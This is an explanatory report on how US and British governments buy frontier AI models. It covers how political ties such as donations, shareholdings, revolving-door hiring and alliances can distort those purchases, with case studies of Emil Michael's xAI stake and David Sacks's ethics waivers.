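# Political ties between AI companies and governments in the public purchase of AI models

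## How governments buy AI models and where political ties can enter

Governments mostly obtain AI by paying private companies for access. Many recent purchases are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few companies make. In the United States, the central buyer is the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. GSA says its AI agreements have widened access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

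The owners, investors and executives of companies that sell AI models may also fund politicians, advise them, employ their former staff or quarrel with them in public. Political closeness means any tie of money, ownership, employment, friendship or declared loyalty between a vendor and people with power over a purchase. The worry is that a vendor might win or lose a contract because of such a tie, or a falling-out, when the decision should depend on quality, price and risk.

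### What a government buys, and from whom

An agency that buys a frontier model usually gets access to it, while the developer or a cloud company keeps the model on its own computers. The agency receives accounts for its staff, or a connection through which its software sends text to the model and receives answers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that most of the contracts and agreements were for services. Vendors charge by the user or by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes.

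Agencies can buy an AI model from a company other than its developer. GSA's 2026 agreement with OpenAI lets agencies buy ChatGPT directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. Under an earlier $1 offer of Anthropic's Claude, one reseller, Carahsoft, had the exclusive right to sell it to agencies. Agencies also get models through other contracts, such as those with system integrators, the firms that assemble and run software for them. GSA advised buyers to check for such access before starting a new purchase, since "the fastest acquisition may be no acquisition" (GSA's *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide now available* (2024)).

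This advice is sensible, but it can leave an agency using a model that nobody there chose over a rival. GAO describes a case at GSA itself, where the vendor of a maintenance-tracking program added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. The advice also means that the politically connected party may be a reseller, a cloud company or an investor, so checking only the developer can miss it.

### What makes models unusual as goods

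Buying AI is "completely different than buying a tank or a truck", Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, said at a forum covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*. One difference is that few companies sell frontier models, so an agency that rules out one has few others to turn to. The Defense Department signed agreements with four companies in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. GSA named three companies the next month when it added frontier models to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. GAO describes an abundance of AI vendors, which is true of the wider market for AI tools.

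The product also changes after the sale. Vendors replace models with new versions, and a model's performance can decline as conditions move away from those it was trained on, which engineers call model drift. Chaudhry said that six-month-old market research is out of date by the time an agency writes the contract. Passing a test when the contract is awarded is therefore weak evidence about the model that staff will use a year later. A vendor under political pressure could also change a model's behaviour without a new contract.

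When a user asks a chatbot whether a tax is fair or a war was justified, the answer can favour one side. Few other office products do this, so political leaders have a reason to care about the output of AI models. The Trump administration has acted on it with an executive order on neutrality in the models that agencies buy, and GSA said in 2025 that it was looking for models with "freedom from ideological bias". Such a demand can be an ordinary quality requirement or a way of rewarding political allies, and the wording alone may not reveal which.

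Switching is also expensive once staff have learned how to use a model and programmers have built other systems around it. The newer federal deals lower one part of this cost, since neither OpenAI's agreement nor the one in Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) commits agencies to a minimum spend. Agencies would still have to pay to rebuild their systems. An agency has the most bargaining power before it depends on a supplier. The Army, for example, turned down a proposed licence for targeting software at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which GAO estimates at over $500 million annually across the fleet.

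### Who decides

In the United States, four groups share decisions about buying AI models, including the political leadership and the program office. The political leadership, made up of the president, the White House offices and the heads of agencies, sets policy and priorities. It can also make its preferences known without signing anything. The program office is the part of an agency that wants the model and will use it. It describes the need and usually supplies the people who judge the offers.

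A contracting officer is the official who can bind the US government to a contract. *1.602-1 Authority*, part of the main US purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation), lets contracting officers enter into, administer or terminate contracts within written limits. Before signing a contract, they must ensure that the purchase meets every legal requirement. A cabinet secretary who wants a certain vendor therefore needs a contracting officer's signature. The signature requirement is a safeguard, but the officer works in the secretary's department.

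GSA's role has grown. In 2025 the president ordered agencies to consolidate their purchasing in GSA, and GSA started OneGov, a programme of government-wide software deals that includes AI models at nominal prices. It also runs USAi, a shared platform offering several companies' models. Ryan Palmer of GSA said the platform is meant to spare other agencies the "boring work" of acquisition and testing (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free*). One expert team can do this work better than dozens of inexperienced ones, but a political tie that biases GSA's judgement can now affect buyers across the government instead of at a single agency.

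### The stages of a purchase

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set out the official steps for buying AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The memorandum exempts the intelligence agencies and AI bought as part of national security systems, so it does not cover some of the most politically charged purchases. It also omits checking officials and companies for conflicts of interest, which other rules govern. The steps below follow the memorandum and add that check.

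1. Stating the need. The program office says what work the model is for. A team of specialists lists the risks and judges whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the model's output would be a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services.
2. Screening people and firms. The agency checks whether anyone taking part has a private interest in the result, and whether a company's other work gives it an unfair advantage. US rules require complete impartiality and forbid preferential treatment unless a statute or regulation allows it.
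3. Choosing a route. The agency can compete a new contract, order from a GSA contract or, if it has the power, sign an other transaction agreement, a deal for research or prototypes outside most ordinary procurement rules. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years. GSA's catalogue spares agencies months of negotiation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).
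4. Writing requirements. The agency turns the need into things it can measure. The Pentagon first funded Maven, a system that picks out possible targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements, and officials found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.
5. Testing. OMB requires agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable. For later independent checks it wants test data that the vendor cannot see. Officials at the government's standards institute told GAO that no well-defined universal AI tests exist yet, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever picks the test.
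6. Agreeing terms. These cover data, intellectual property, permitted uses, monitoring and the means of leaving. The federal disaster agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then could not require the vendor to carry out tests after the award.
7. Award. The contracting officer signs.
8. Use. The agency authorises the system to operate and monitors it. A GSA clause in force since October 2026 gives vendors seven days to report changes that materially increase bias or weaken performance, and lets the government suspend a model at any time, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.
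9. Renewal or termination. Google, for instance, extended its Gemini deal with GSA in November 2026 after the previous one expired (Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

Real purchases do not always follow this order. With a catalogue contract, much of the sequence happens twice, first when GSA screens the vendor and agrees terms, and again when an agency places an order. Political influence can therefore enter both when GSA decides which products to offer and when an agency chooses among them. The administration is also rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The first large batch of proposed rules, which includes changes to contract protests, came out in June 2026 (GovExec's *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (2026)).

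### Five kinds of political tie

Political ties between vendors and governments fall roughly into donations, officials' shareholdings, staff moving between them, personal alliances, and public agreement or disagreement with policy. Each gives influence over different people, so each is most likely to matter at a different stage of the purchase. The matching below is inferred from who holds which power, and a determined leader could interfere at any stage.

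Political donations go to candidates, parties and political committees, which are separate from the program office. They are most likely to affect a purchase when the government decides how to buy, because a leader can press for a quick deal with one company instead of a competition. The contracting officer might sign a deal influenced by a donation without knowing about the donation.

An official who owns shares in a vendor has a reason to favor it even if nobody asks them to. The official gains when that vendor wins, and so does an official who has invested in a cloud company that resells the model or in a fund that invested in the developer. The agency should catch this during screening. If it doesn't, the harm comes at the award, when the official helps compare the offers.

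Staff move between vendors and government in both directions, which most affects how requirements are written. A former vendor employee may unintentionally describe the agency's need in terms that fit the one product they know well. An official hoping for a job at a vendor has a motive to do this deliberately. Agencies cannot simply avoid people with industry ties, because many people with the right knowledge have worked in the industry, and officials at all five agencies that GAO questioned on this said they had too little access to technical experts.

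Personal alliances, such as a friendship between a president and a company's founder, are harder to trace because they may leave no financial record. They can also end abruptly, which exposes decisions about renewing or terminating a contract to political influence. If an alliance helped a company win a contract, a quarrel may later put that contract at risk even if the product has not changed.

Public agreement with government policy is the easiest tie to observe and probably the least informative. When GSA announced its 2026 agreement with OpenAI, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was honoured to help "advance key goals of America's AI Action Plan", the administration's programme for AI. Suppliers often say such things in joint announcements. That October, GSA also signed a broadly similar discount agreement with Anthropic, which had been in open dispute with the Pentagon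 over the military's use of its models. Disagreement is most likely to matter when the two sides negotiate terms, because the company may have publicly objected to a use that the government wants the contract to allow.

### Favour and punishment

Politics can distort a purchase through undeserved favour or undeserved punishment. A vendor receives undeserved favour when it gets a contract, an easier test or better terms that its product and price would not have earned. It receives undeserved punishment when it loses business, or the chance to compete for it, for reasons unrelated to its product, its price or a real risk. Because there are so few sellers, shutting out one company can also favour the others, which get the work it loses.

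A political tie or quarrel affected a purchase if the same officials would have made a different decision about the same offer without it. The existence of a tie does not settle this, because large AI companies have many dealings with government, and the winner of an honest competition will often have political ties. Suppose, for illustration, that every purchase influenced by favour involves a tie, and that 80 per cent of honest purchases do too. Someone who initially put the chance of favour at 10 per cent should raise it only to about 12 per cent on learning of a tie.

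Political punishment is similarly hard to identify. A vendor that criticises the government may also have refused a term the agency needed, or its product may perform badly. OMB lists ordinary grounds for reconsidering a system, including changes in cost, the agency's needs and the model's performance.

Evidence that a political tie affected a purchase is stronger when the agency departed from normal practice at a stage the tie could have influenced. For example, it might have dropped a competition without giving a reason, set a requirement that only one product could meet, or imposed a suspension with no recorded fault. The evidence is stronger still if the agency treated other vendors in the same position differently. Finding these departures depends on records, which are weak at the four agencies whose acquisitions GAO reviewed. None of them systematically collected lessons from its acquisitions,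 even for systems it had dropped, though all four have agreed to start. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost. That is an ordinary reason, but officials told GAO that they had not documented the lessons.

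## Checking the officials for conflicts of interest

Before an agency buys an AI model, it has to find out whether anyone shaping the decision could make money from it. In the United States, this check is based mainly on a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, which bars officials from working on matters where they have a financial stake. An official has a conflict of interest when a decision within their job could affect their private interests, but commits a crime only by taking part in that decision without permission.

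### The test in section 208

An executive-branch official violates section 208 by participating personally and substantially in a particular matter that they know will directly and predictably affect their own financial interest. Prosecutors need not show a bribe, a biased decision or a loss to the taxpayer. The penalty is up to one year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful. Every part of the test must be met, so an official under suspicion usually argues that one part is missing.

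Participation is personal if the official acts directly or actively supervises a subordinate who does. It is substantial if it is significant to the matter, and advice or a recommendation can be enough even when someone else signs. Holding the senior post is not enough by itself, so a department head whose staff picked a chatbot without telling her has not participated. She probably has participated if she told the evaluators which company to call. Outsiders find participation the hardest part to establish, since a spoken hint leaves no record in the contract file.

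A contract is the clearest example of a "particular matter" under federal ethics rules. The term also covers policies that focus on a small, identifiable class of companies, but not broad policies that affect a large and varied group. This distinction is hard to apply to AI. A plan to spread AI through the whole government sounds broad, but only a few companies sell frontier models, so an instruction to buy more of them could benefit a handful of firms. An adviser who holds shares in half the likely sellers could still defend that instruction as general policy.

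A financial effect is direct when it has a close causal link to the decision, and predictable when it is a real rather than speculative possibility. Its size is irrelevant. Awarding a contract to a company normally has such an effect on its shareholders, and rejecting its bid can too. The link is weaker when an official owns part of a firm that only competes with the winner or supplies it.

The law treats the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor child, business partner and prospective employer, and of any organisation the official serves, as the official's own. Prospective employers often create conflicts at the end of a term. When the Pentagon's technology chief Michael Griffin resigned in 2020 for an undisclosed private-sector job, CREW, a watchdog group, requested records that would show whether he had stayed out of matters affecting his next employer.

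Small holdings in listed companies are exempt, up to $15,000 when the company is a party to the matter. The exemption does not cover shares in private companies, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were all private.

Section 208 does not apply to the president or vice-president. It also covers only financial interests, so it does not stop an official from favouring a friend's company or trying to hurt a company whose founder insulted the president. A separate impartiality rule covers some personal ties, such as those to an employer the official left within the past year, but breaking it can lead only to discipline, not criminal charges.

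### Recusal, sale or waiver

An official with a conflict can stay out of the matter, get rid of the interest or obtain permission to keep both.

Recusal means staying out of decisions that involve the conflict. It costs the official nothing and can start the same day, so it makes sense when the conflict concerns one company and the job covers many. It works less well for an official in charge of buying frontier models. Few vendors sell them, and a decision about one affects its rivals, so an honest recusal might remove the official from most of the job. Recusal also depends on subordinates disregarding what their boss owns, and an outsider can verify it only if the agency records which decisions the official stayed out of.

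Selling the asset, or divestiture, is cleaner because it ends the interest, but a founder or early investor may owe a lot of tax on the gain. Congress addressed this with the certificate of divestiture, which defers the tax. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees the executive branch's ethics programme, can issue one when a conflict law or a Senate committee requires the sale. The seller then has 60 days to reinvest in permitted property, according to a 2026 OGE certificate. Permitted property means government bonds or diversified funds, and the tax is deferred until the official sells those. On a gain of $10 million, at the top federal rate of 20 per cent on long-term gains, the certificate defers $2 million in tax.

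OGE cannot issue a certificate for property that the official has already sold, according to the rule reproduced by FindLaw, so an official has a good reason to wait for the certificate before selling. But requesting the certificate does not extend a deadline to divest, according to the regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile, and it does not permit the official to work on the matter in the meantime. Shares in a private company can also be slow to sell, because the owner has to find a buyer and often needs the company's consent.

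An ethics waiver is written permission for an official to take part in a decision despite having a financial interest in it, usually because the interest is considered too small to affect the integrity of the official's work. The best argument for waivers is that governments need people who understand AI, many of whom have invested in it, and some holdings are trivial to their owner or impossible to sell. But a waiver removes only the criminal liability and leaves the conflict in place. The official responsible for appointing an adviser also grants the waiver, and so judges the investments of someone they wanted in the job.

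### Bid secrets and job offers

Section 208 dates from 1962, but the rules on bids came out of a later scandal. In 1986 a defence contractor in Virginia told investigators that a consultant had offered to sell him a competitor's bid information. In an investigation called Operation Ill Wind, the FBI and the Navy's investigators tapped telephones for nearly two years, then made the case public in June 1988 with searches across the country. Consultants, many of them former officials, had been buying bid secrets inside the Pentagon and selling them to contractors. Prosecutors convicted more than 60 people and companies, and the government took in $622 million in fines, recoveries and forfeitures. Melvyn Paisley, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, got four years in prison for his part.

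Congress passed the Procurement Integrity Act that November. It forbids officials to disclose a bidder's prices and proposals, or the agency's evaluation papers, before the award, and forbids anyone to knowingly obtain them. If an official working on a purchase above the small-purchase threshold hears from a bidder about a job, the official must promptly report the contact in writing, then either turn the job down or withdraw from the purchase. People who held certain key posts on a contract worth more than $10 million cannot take pay from the winner for a year after leaving, though they can work for a division that makes different products.

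The Act was written for competed contracts, but Congress extended it to the Pentagon's prototype agreements, which the department used for its July 2025 AI awards. The Act's dollar thresholds suit AI less well. A deal that offers a model across the government for $1 may fall below them, even though it may be worth far more to the vendor because it gets staff used to the product.

Darleen Druyun's case shows why there are rules on officials taking jobs with contractors. Druyun was the Air Force's second-ranking acquisition official, and in 2002 she was negotiating a plan to lease 100 tanker aircraft from Boeing for about $23 billion. That September her daughter, who worked at Boeing, emailed the company to say that Druyun was about to retire and might be available. On 17 October Druyun met Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, in Orlando and discussed a job. The next day Sears described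 it to colleagues as a "non-meeting". Druyun did not withdraw from Boeing matters until 5 November. She joined the company in January 2003 with a $250,000 salary and a $50,000 signing bonus.

Boeing fired both Druyun and Sears that November. Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 2004 and at first said that the job talks had not affected her work. After failing a lie-detector test, she admitted that she had agreed to a higher tanker price than she thought right, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. She also admitted favouring the company in earlier deals because it had hired her daughter and future son-in-law at her request. She was sentenced to nine months in prison and Sears to four. Congress ended the lease plan, and in 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this case and another over documents taken from its competitor Lockheed Martin.

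The earlier favours are more instructive for AI. Section 208 does not count an adult daughter's job as a parent's financial interest, so a check of Druyun's shareholdings would have found nothing. Boeing's competitors also did not know they had grounds to complain until she confessed. Lockheed Martin and others then protested to the GAO, which in February 2005 sustained challenges to two Boeing awards, one for upgrading C-130 transport planes and one for a small guided bomb. By then the C-130 award was more than three years old. The GAO found that a biased official had played a significant part, so it required the Air Force to show that her bias had not harmed the losing bidders, which the Air Force could not do.

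Investigators proved the Ill Wind case with wiretaps and the Druyun case with emails and a confession, which an ordinary ethics review does not gather. Such a review mostly catches interests that officials report themselves, so a clean one is modest evidence that a purchase was honest.

### Emil Michael and xAI

Those reports can still raise hard questions. The best-documented example in AI concerns Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in effect its chief technology officer. According to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (Lazarus, 2026), he makes decisions for "the biggest AI customer on the planet".

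Before he took office, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked him to stay out of matters involving former employers and clients for four years, as his predecessor Heidi Shyu had agreed to do, and to sell holdings that the Pentagon's contracts could affect. His ethics agreement (Office of Government Ethics, 2025) sets the period at two years for organisations he had served. It lists 33 holdings for him to sell within 90 days of confirmation, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. He could keep others if he recused himself. The Pentagon reasoned that recusal over Cerebras, which makes AI chips, would not substantially limit his ability to do the job.

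The list of holdings to sell does not include xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, although IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports that he disclosed a stake in it that same month. He held the shares through KQ Partners, which is not on the list either. The agreement still restricted his work on xAI matters, because in its opening section he promised to stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect his financial interests, unless he had a waiver or an exemption.

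The dates below come from IBTimes UK, the ethics agreement and two other reports. *Emil Michael Confirmed as DOD Under Secretary for Research & Engineering* (Edwards, 2025) covers Michael's confirmation, and *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2025) covers his swearing-in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Michael discloses an xAI stake worth $500,000 to $1 million |
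| 14 May 2025 | The Senate confirms him, 54 to 43 |
| 20 May 2025 | He is sworn in |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon chooses xAI as one of four frontier-model suppliers |
| 12 August 2025 | The 90 days for selling the listed holdings end |
| 18 December 2025 | OGE issues a certificate of divestiture for his xAI stake |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces an agreement to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform |
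| 9 January 2026 | Michael sells the stake for $5 million to $25 million |

He therefore owned the shares for his first 234 days in office, including the 18 days after the second xAI deal.

His gain is less certain than the headlines suggest, because disclosure forms give values as ranges. The forms put the stake at $500,000 to $1 million in March and the sale at $5 million to $25 million. His gain over the March value was therefore between $4 million and $24.5 million, or 400 to 4,900 per cent. IBTimes UK gives a gain of $24 million, which is the top of the sale range minus the top of the March range. That figure is possible, but it is close to the maximum and nobody outside the sale can confirm it.

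Even the $4 million may not all have accrued while he was in office. When Musk merged xAI with his social network X in March 2025, he valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Press reports put the merged company at around $230 billion in January 2026. Its value had roughly doubled, whereas Michael's stake rose at least fivefold on paper. One possible explanation is that the March figure for his stake was out of date or conservative, since filers may use methods such as book value for shares that do not trade. If so, some of the apparent gain came before he joined the Pentagon. It is also unclear from the figures how much of the rise, if any, came from Pentagon business. A contract capped at $200 million is small relative to a company worth $230 billion, though a government endorsement can help a young company raise money.

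The legal question is whether Michael participated in the awards, which is more likely for December than for July. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office made the July awards, when it did not yet report to him and he had held his post for less than two months. The department moved the office under him in August, so by December he was in charge of the people running GenAI.mil, which he promoted in public. That does not prove he participated, since being in charge is not the same as actively supervising a deal.

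OGE issues a certificate of divestiture only when a sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules or a Senate committee's demand, and IBTimes UK reports that Michael's was meant to keep him within the conflict laws. So by 18 December, ethics officials had concluded that his xAI stake conflicted with his job. Four days later, the department announced the new xAI agreement while he still owned the shares. Waiting for the certificate is a fair reason for selling late only if he stayed out of xAI matters in the meantime.

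Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told reporters that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official hold AI stock while working on AI. He said such an official "would have a very high chance of violating the criminal statute". The Pentagon did not answer detailed questions, but its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any claim otherwise was false. That could well be true. If Michael had a waiver or recused himself from both xAI decisions, he complied, however bad the dates look. But Parnell mentioned neither in his reply, and a dated memorandum showing one would settle most of the matter.

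Michael also owned shares in Perplexity, an AI search company he had advised. His agreement let him keep them if he recused himself. Gizmodo's *Pentagon's Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons*, drawing on reporting by The Lever, put the stake at $2 million to $10 million and suggested that it gave him a motive in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He was the department's most visible critic of the company. In interviews such as the one covered by Ma (2026), Michael has explained the dispute by saying that the military had come to depend on a supplier whose restrictions it could not accept. He has since sold the Perplexity stake as well.

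The concern about Perplexity is weaker than the one about xAI. Section 208 requires a predictable effect, and it is hard to predict whether Perplexity would gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Perplexity is not a straightforward rival, because it has offered Anthropic's models to its own customers. xAI would have been more likely to benefit, but Michael had sold his xAI shares weeks before the dispute peaked in late February 2026.

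Michael's agreement also shows that the law leaves out some indirect financial ties. He kept digital tokens in Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded. Altman also runs OpenAI, another of the four companies chosen in July. A contract with OpenAI would have no direct effect on the value of those tokens, so section 208 would probably not stop Michael from working on one.

### David Sacks's waivers

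David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, took the other route. He advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 as a special government employee, a temporary official who is expected to serve at most 130 days in a year and may keep an outside job. Section 208 applies in full to special government employees, but they cannot get a certificate of divestiture, so selling their assets costs them more than it would cost a permanent official.

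The White House gave Sacks two waivers, one for cryptocurrency on 5 March 2025 and one for AI that June. A letter from Warren to OGE, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), sets out the terms of the crypto waiver. Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, including at least $85 million of his own. His remaining stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investments. The White House concluded that his crypto interests were "not so substantial" as to affect the integrity of his work.

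Measuring a stake against the owner's wealth makes some sense, because a sum that would tempt a civil servant may not tempt a billionaire. But it also lets the richest officials keep the largest stakes. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8 per cent is $38 million. Sacks's full financial disclosure was not public, so outsiders could not check the percentage or the total it was based on.

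David Sacks's AI holdings drew more attention. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks and his firm, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report by NPR, also found more than 400 such investments, though he had sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. These counts show how widely his interests were spread, but very little about how much he stood to gain from any one decision. Many of the companies are probably small, and "ties to AI" now describes a large part of the software industry.

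Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks said that the Times had ignored the facts and that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments. "So not only is this job not benefiting me, it's actually cost me," he said on his podcast. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments.

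For the crypto waiver, at least, the decision belonged to the agency, in this case the White House, and the document describes OGE only as consulted. OGE was not a strong check on the White House by then either. Trump had dismissed its Senate-confirmed director in February 2025, and by May its acting head was Jamieson Greer, who was also the president's trade representative.

The other dispute was over how many days Sacks had worked. The looser rules for special government employees make sense because their work is short-term. *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation into Trump Crypto & AI* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, puts Sacks's 130th day at 29 May 2025 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or 25 July if he had worked only on business days. The lawmakers' letter went out on the administration's 166th business day, which is a reason to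 ask for his timesheets but does not show a breach. Sacks had planned to spend half his time in Silicon Valley, and at half the business days he would have reached only 83. The 130-day limit also applies to the days expected at the time of appointment, so exceeding it would not automatically make him a regular employee, though it would make a second such appointment hard to justify.

Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, says that 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Waivers are easier to get for members of advisory committees, because the government can grant one if its need for the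 member outweighs the conflict of interest.

As an adviser, Sacks had no authority to sign contracts, but he could influence demand. He co-wrote the AI Action Plan, which called for wide adoption of AI across the government, especially at the Pentagon. Section 208 is weakest against this kind of influence because it applies only to particular matters, and a plan this broad may not count as one. If it doesn't, he would have needed no waiver to work on it.

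### Britain's written assessment

American law relies mostly on individual officials to know what they own and stay out of decisions that affect it. Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, makes the public body buying the goods or services responsible for checking for conflicts. Before advertising a contract, the body must prepare a conflicts assessment, a written record of the conflicts it has identified and what it has done about them. It must keep the assessment under review and confirm in its public notices that it has prepared one.

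The British duty is wider in ways that matter for political ties. It covers personal and professional interests as well as financial ones, including indirect interests. The Act applies to ministers who act in relation to the purchase, while section 208 does not cover the president. The public body must take reasonable steps to stop a conflict from giving a supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage, so a personal interest in harming a company also counts. If circumstances might lead a reasonable person to wrongly suspect a conflict, the assessment must record how the body will show that there is none.

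Under such a rule the Pentagon would have had to record, before each competition, who among those involved held xAI shares and how it was keeping them out. That would have answered the main question about Michael for the department, but the public might still not have learned the answer. British buyers must announce that they have made an assessment but do not have to publish it, and the Act exempts some contracts on national security grounds. The penalties are also milder, since a supplier can sue over a breach but an official who ignores a conflict does not commit a crime under the Act.

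## Checking the company's political ties

A purchase can be unfair even when no official has a stake in it, because the company may have shaped the competition or funded a politician's campaign. Federal purchasing rules restrict companies whose other work conflicts with a bid, and election law bans political contributions by federal contractors, but neither covers a friendship between a founder and a president.

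### Conflicts in a company's other work

An organisational conflict of interest arises when a company's other work or relationships could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage in bidding. The GAO identified three types in a 1995 decision, according to *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

A company has unequal access to information when it has learned something through government work that its competitors for another contract don't know. Suppose an agency's evaluators paste competing bids into a chatbot to summarise them. If the chatbot's maker is also bidding, its competitors' prices have passed through its computers. Its contract for the chatbot might forbid the company from reading or keeping the bids, but the other bidders would have to trust that it complied.

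Biased ground rules arise when a company helps set the terms of a competition that it then enters. An AI developer that writes an agency's test for models could choose tasks its own model does well on, perhaps without meaning to. A contractor that writes the work statement for a purchase usually cannot supply what the agency then buys. But *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a comparison of the old and new rules by the law firm Schwabe, describes wide exceptions to this rule. One applies when more than one contractor helped to write the document. Two large developers could therefore draft a test together and both compete for the purchase, which might leave a smaller competitor no better off than if one of them had written the test alone.

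A company has impaired objectivity when its advice to the government could affect its own profits. A consultancy might compare several models for an agency while earning a commission on one of them. An agency could also create this conflict by having one vendor's model grade competing models' answers.

Contracting officers must look for these conflicts as early as possible and deal with any significant one before they award the contract. An agency can remove an information advantage by giving every bidder the same information, or prevent one by separating the staff who have seen competitors' data from those who prepare the bid. Separating staff does little for impaired objectivity, because the company profits from a slanted evaluation whoever writes it, so the agency needs a different evaluator. For biased ground rules, the usual remedy is to bar the company that wrote them from competing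 for a fixed period. When only about four companies could supply the model, excluding one weakens competition, so an agency does better to write the test itself and let every vendor comment on a draft.

The head of the agency, or a senior delegate, can also waive the rules in writing. The contracting officer must give a company reasons and a chance to respond before refusing it a contract over a conflict. This gives companies some protection, which matters to a vendor that has fallen out with the government. Officers have to document their judgement only when they see a substantive issue, so if a contract file has no conflict analysis, the officer may have found no such issue or may never have looked for one.

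The 2025 overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) barely changed any of this. Schwabe's comparison shows mostly wording changes, such as "must" for "shall". A larger reform was already under way, because Congress had ordered an update of the conflict rules in 2022. A proposal published that January (Federal Register, 2025) would have defined the three types of conflict and moved the rules next to those on officials' ethics. Its new clauses might also require companies to disclose much more, the law firm Wiley warned in *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. The overhaul left this proposal out. Bradley (2025) told the Commerce Department's buyers in *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* that "subsequent policy" would address it.

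The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* has required Pentagon contracting officers to use the reworded rules since 17 February 2026. Another Wiley alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), reports that the government proposed a permanent version of Part 9 in September 2026. These rules do not bind the Pentagon's prototype agreements with AI companies, though the Pentagon could write similar protections into them.

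### The ban on contractors' contributions

Congress first barred federal contractors from giving to federal campaigns in 1940. The current statute, 52 U.S.C. § 30119, forbids a contractor to contribute "directly or indirectly" to a party, committee or candidate, or to anyone for a political purpose, according to the court opinion reprinted by FindLaw. The ban aims to stop companies from buying contracts with donations and officials from demanding donations in return for contracts.

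The contribution ban starts when the agency asks for proposals or negotiations begin, whichever is earlier, according to the Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Federal government contractors (2024)*. It ends when the company finishes the work or negotiations end, whichever is later. A losing bidder can therefore give again once negotiations end. A company in GSA's catalogue may have to wait much longer, since those contracts can run for 20 years.

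The table summarises the FEC's guidance and a lawyer's account in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026). A super PAC is a committee that can raise unlimited sums if it spends them independently of candidates.

| Gift | Does the contractor ban forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Company money to a federal candidate, party or super PAC | Yes |
| Personal money from an individual who holds the contract | Yes |
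| Personal money from a corporation's executive, employee or shareholder | No, unless the company reimburses it |
| Money that a company's political action committee raises from its senior staff | No |
| Company money to a state or local campaign | No, though state law may |
| Company money to a presidential inaugural committee | No |

These distinctions favour the rich. A freelance analyst with a small federal contract cannot give $50 to a candidate for Congress, but the main shareholder of a company with billions of dollars in contracts can give $50 million to a super PAC. Individual contractors challenged the ban on their contributions in *Wagner v. FEC* (2015). The D.C. Circuit upheld it, holding that the danger of corruption was as serious as in 1940. The court did not decide whether the ban could apply to contributions to super PACs, because the plaintiffs had not contested that, but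 the FEC does apply it to them.

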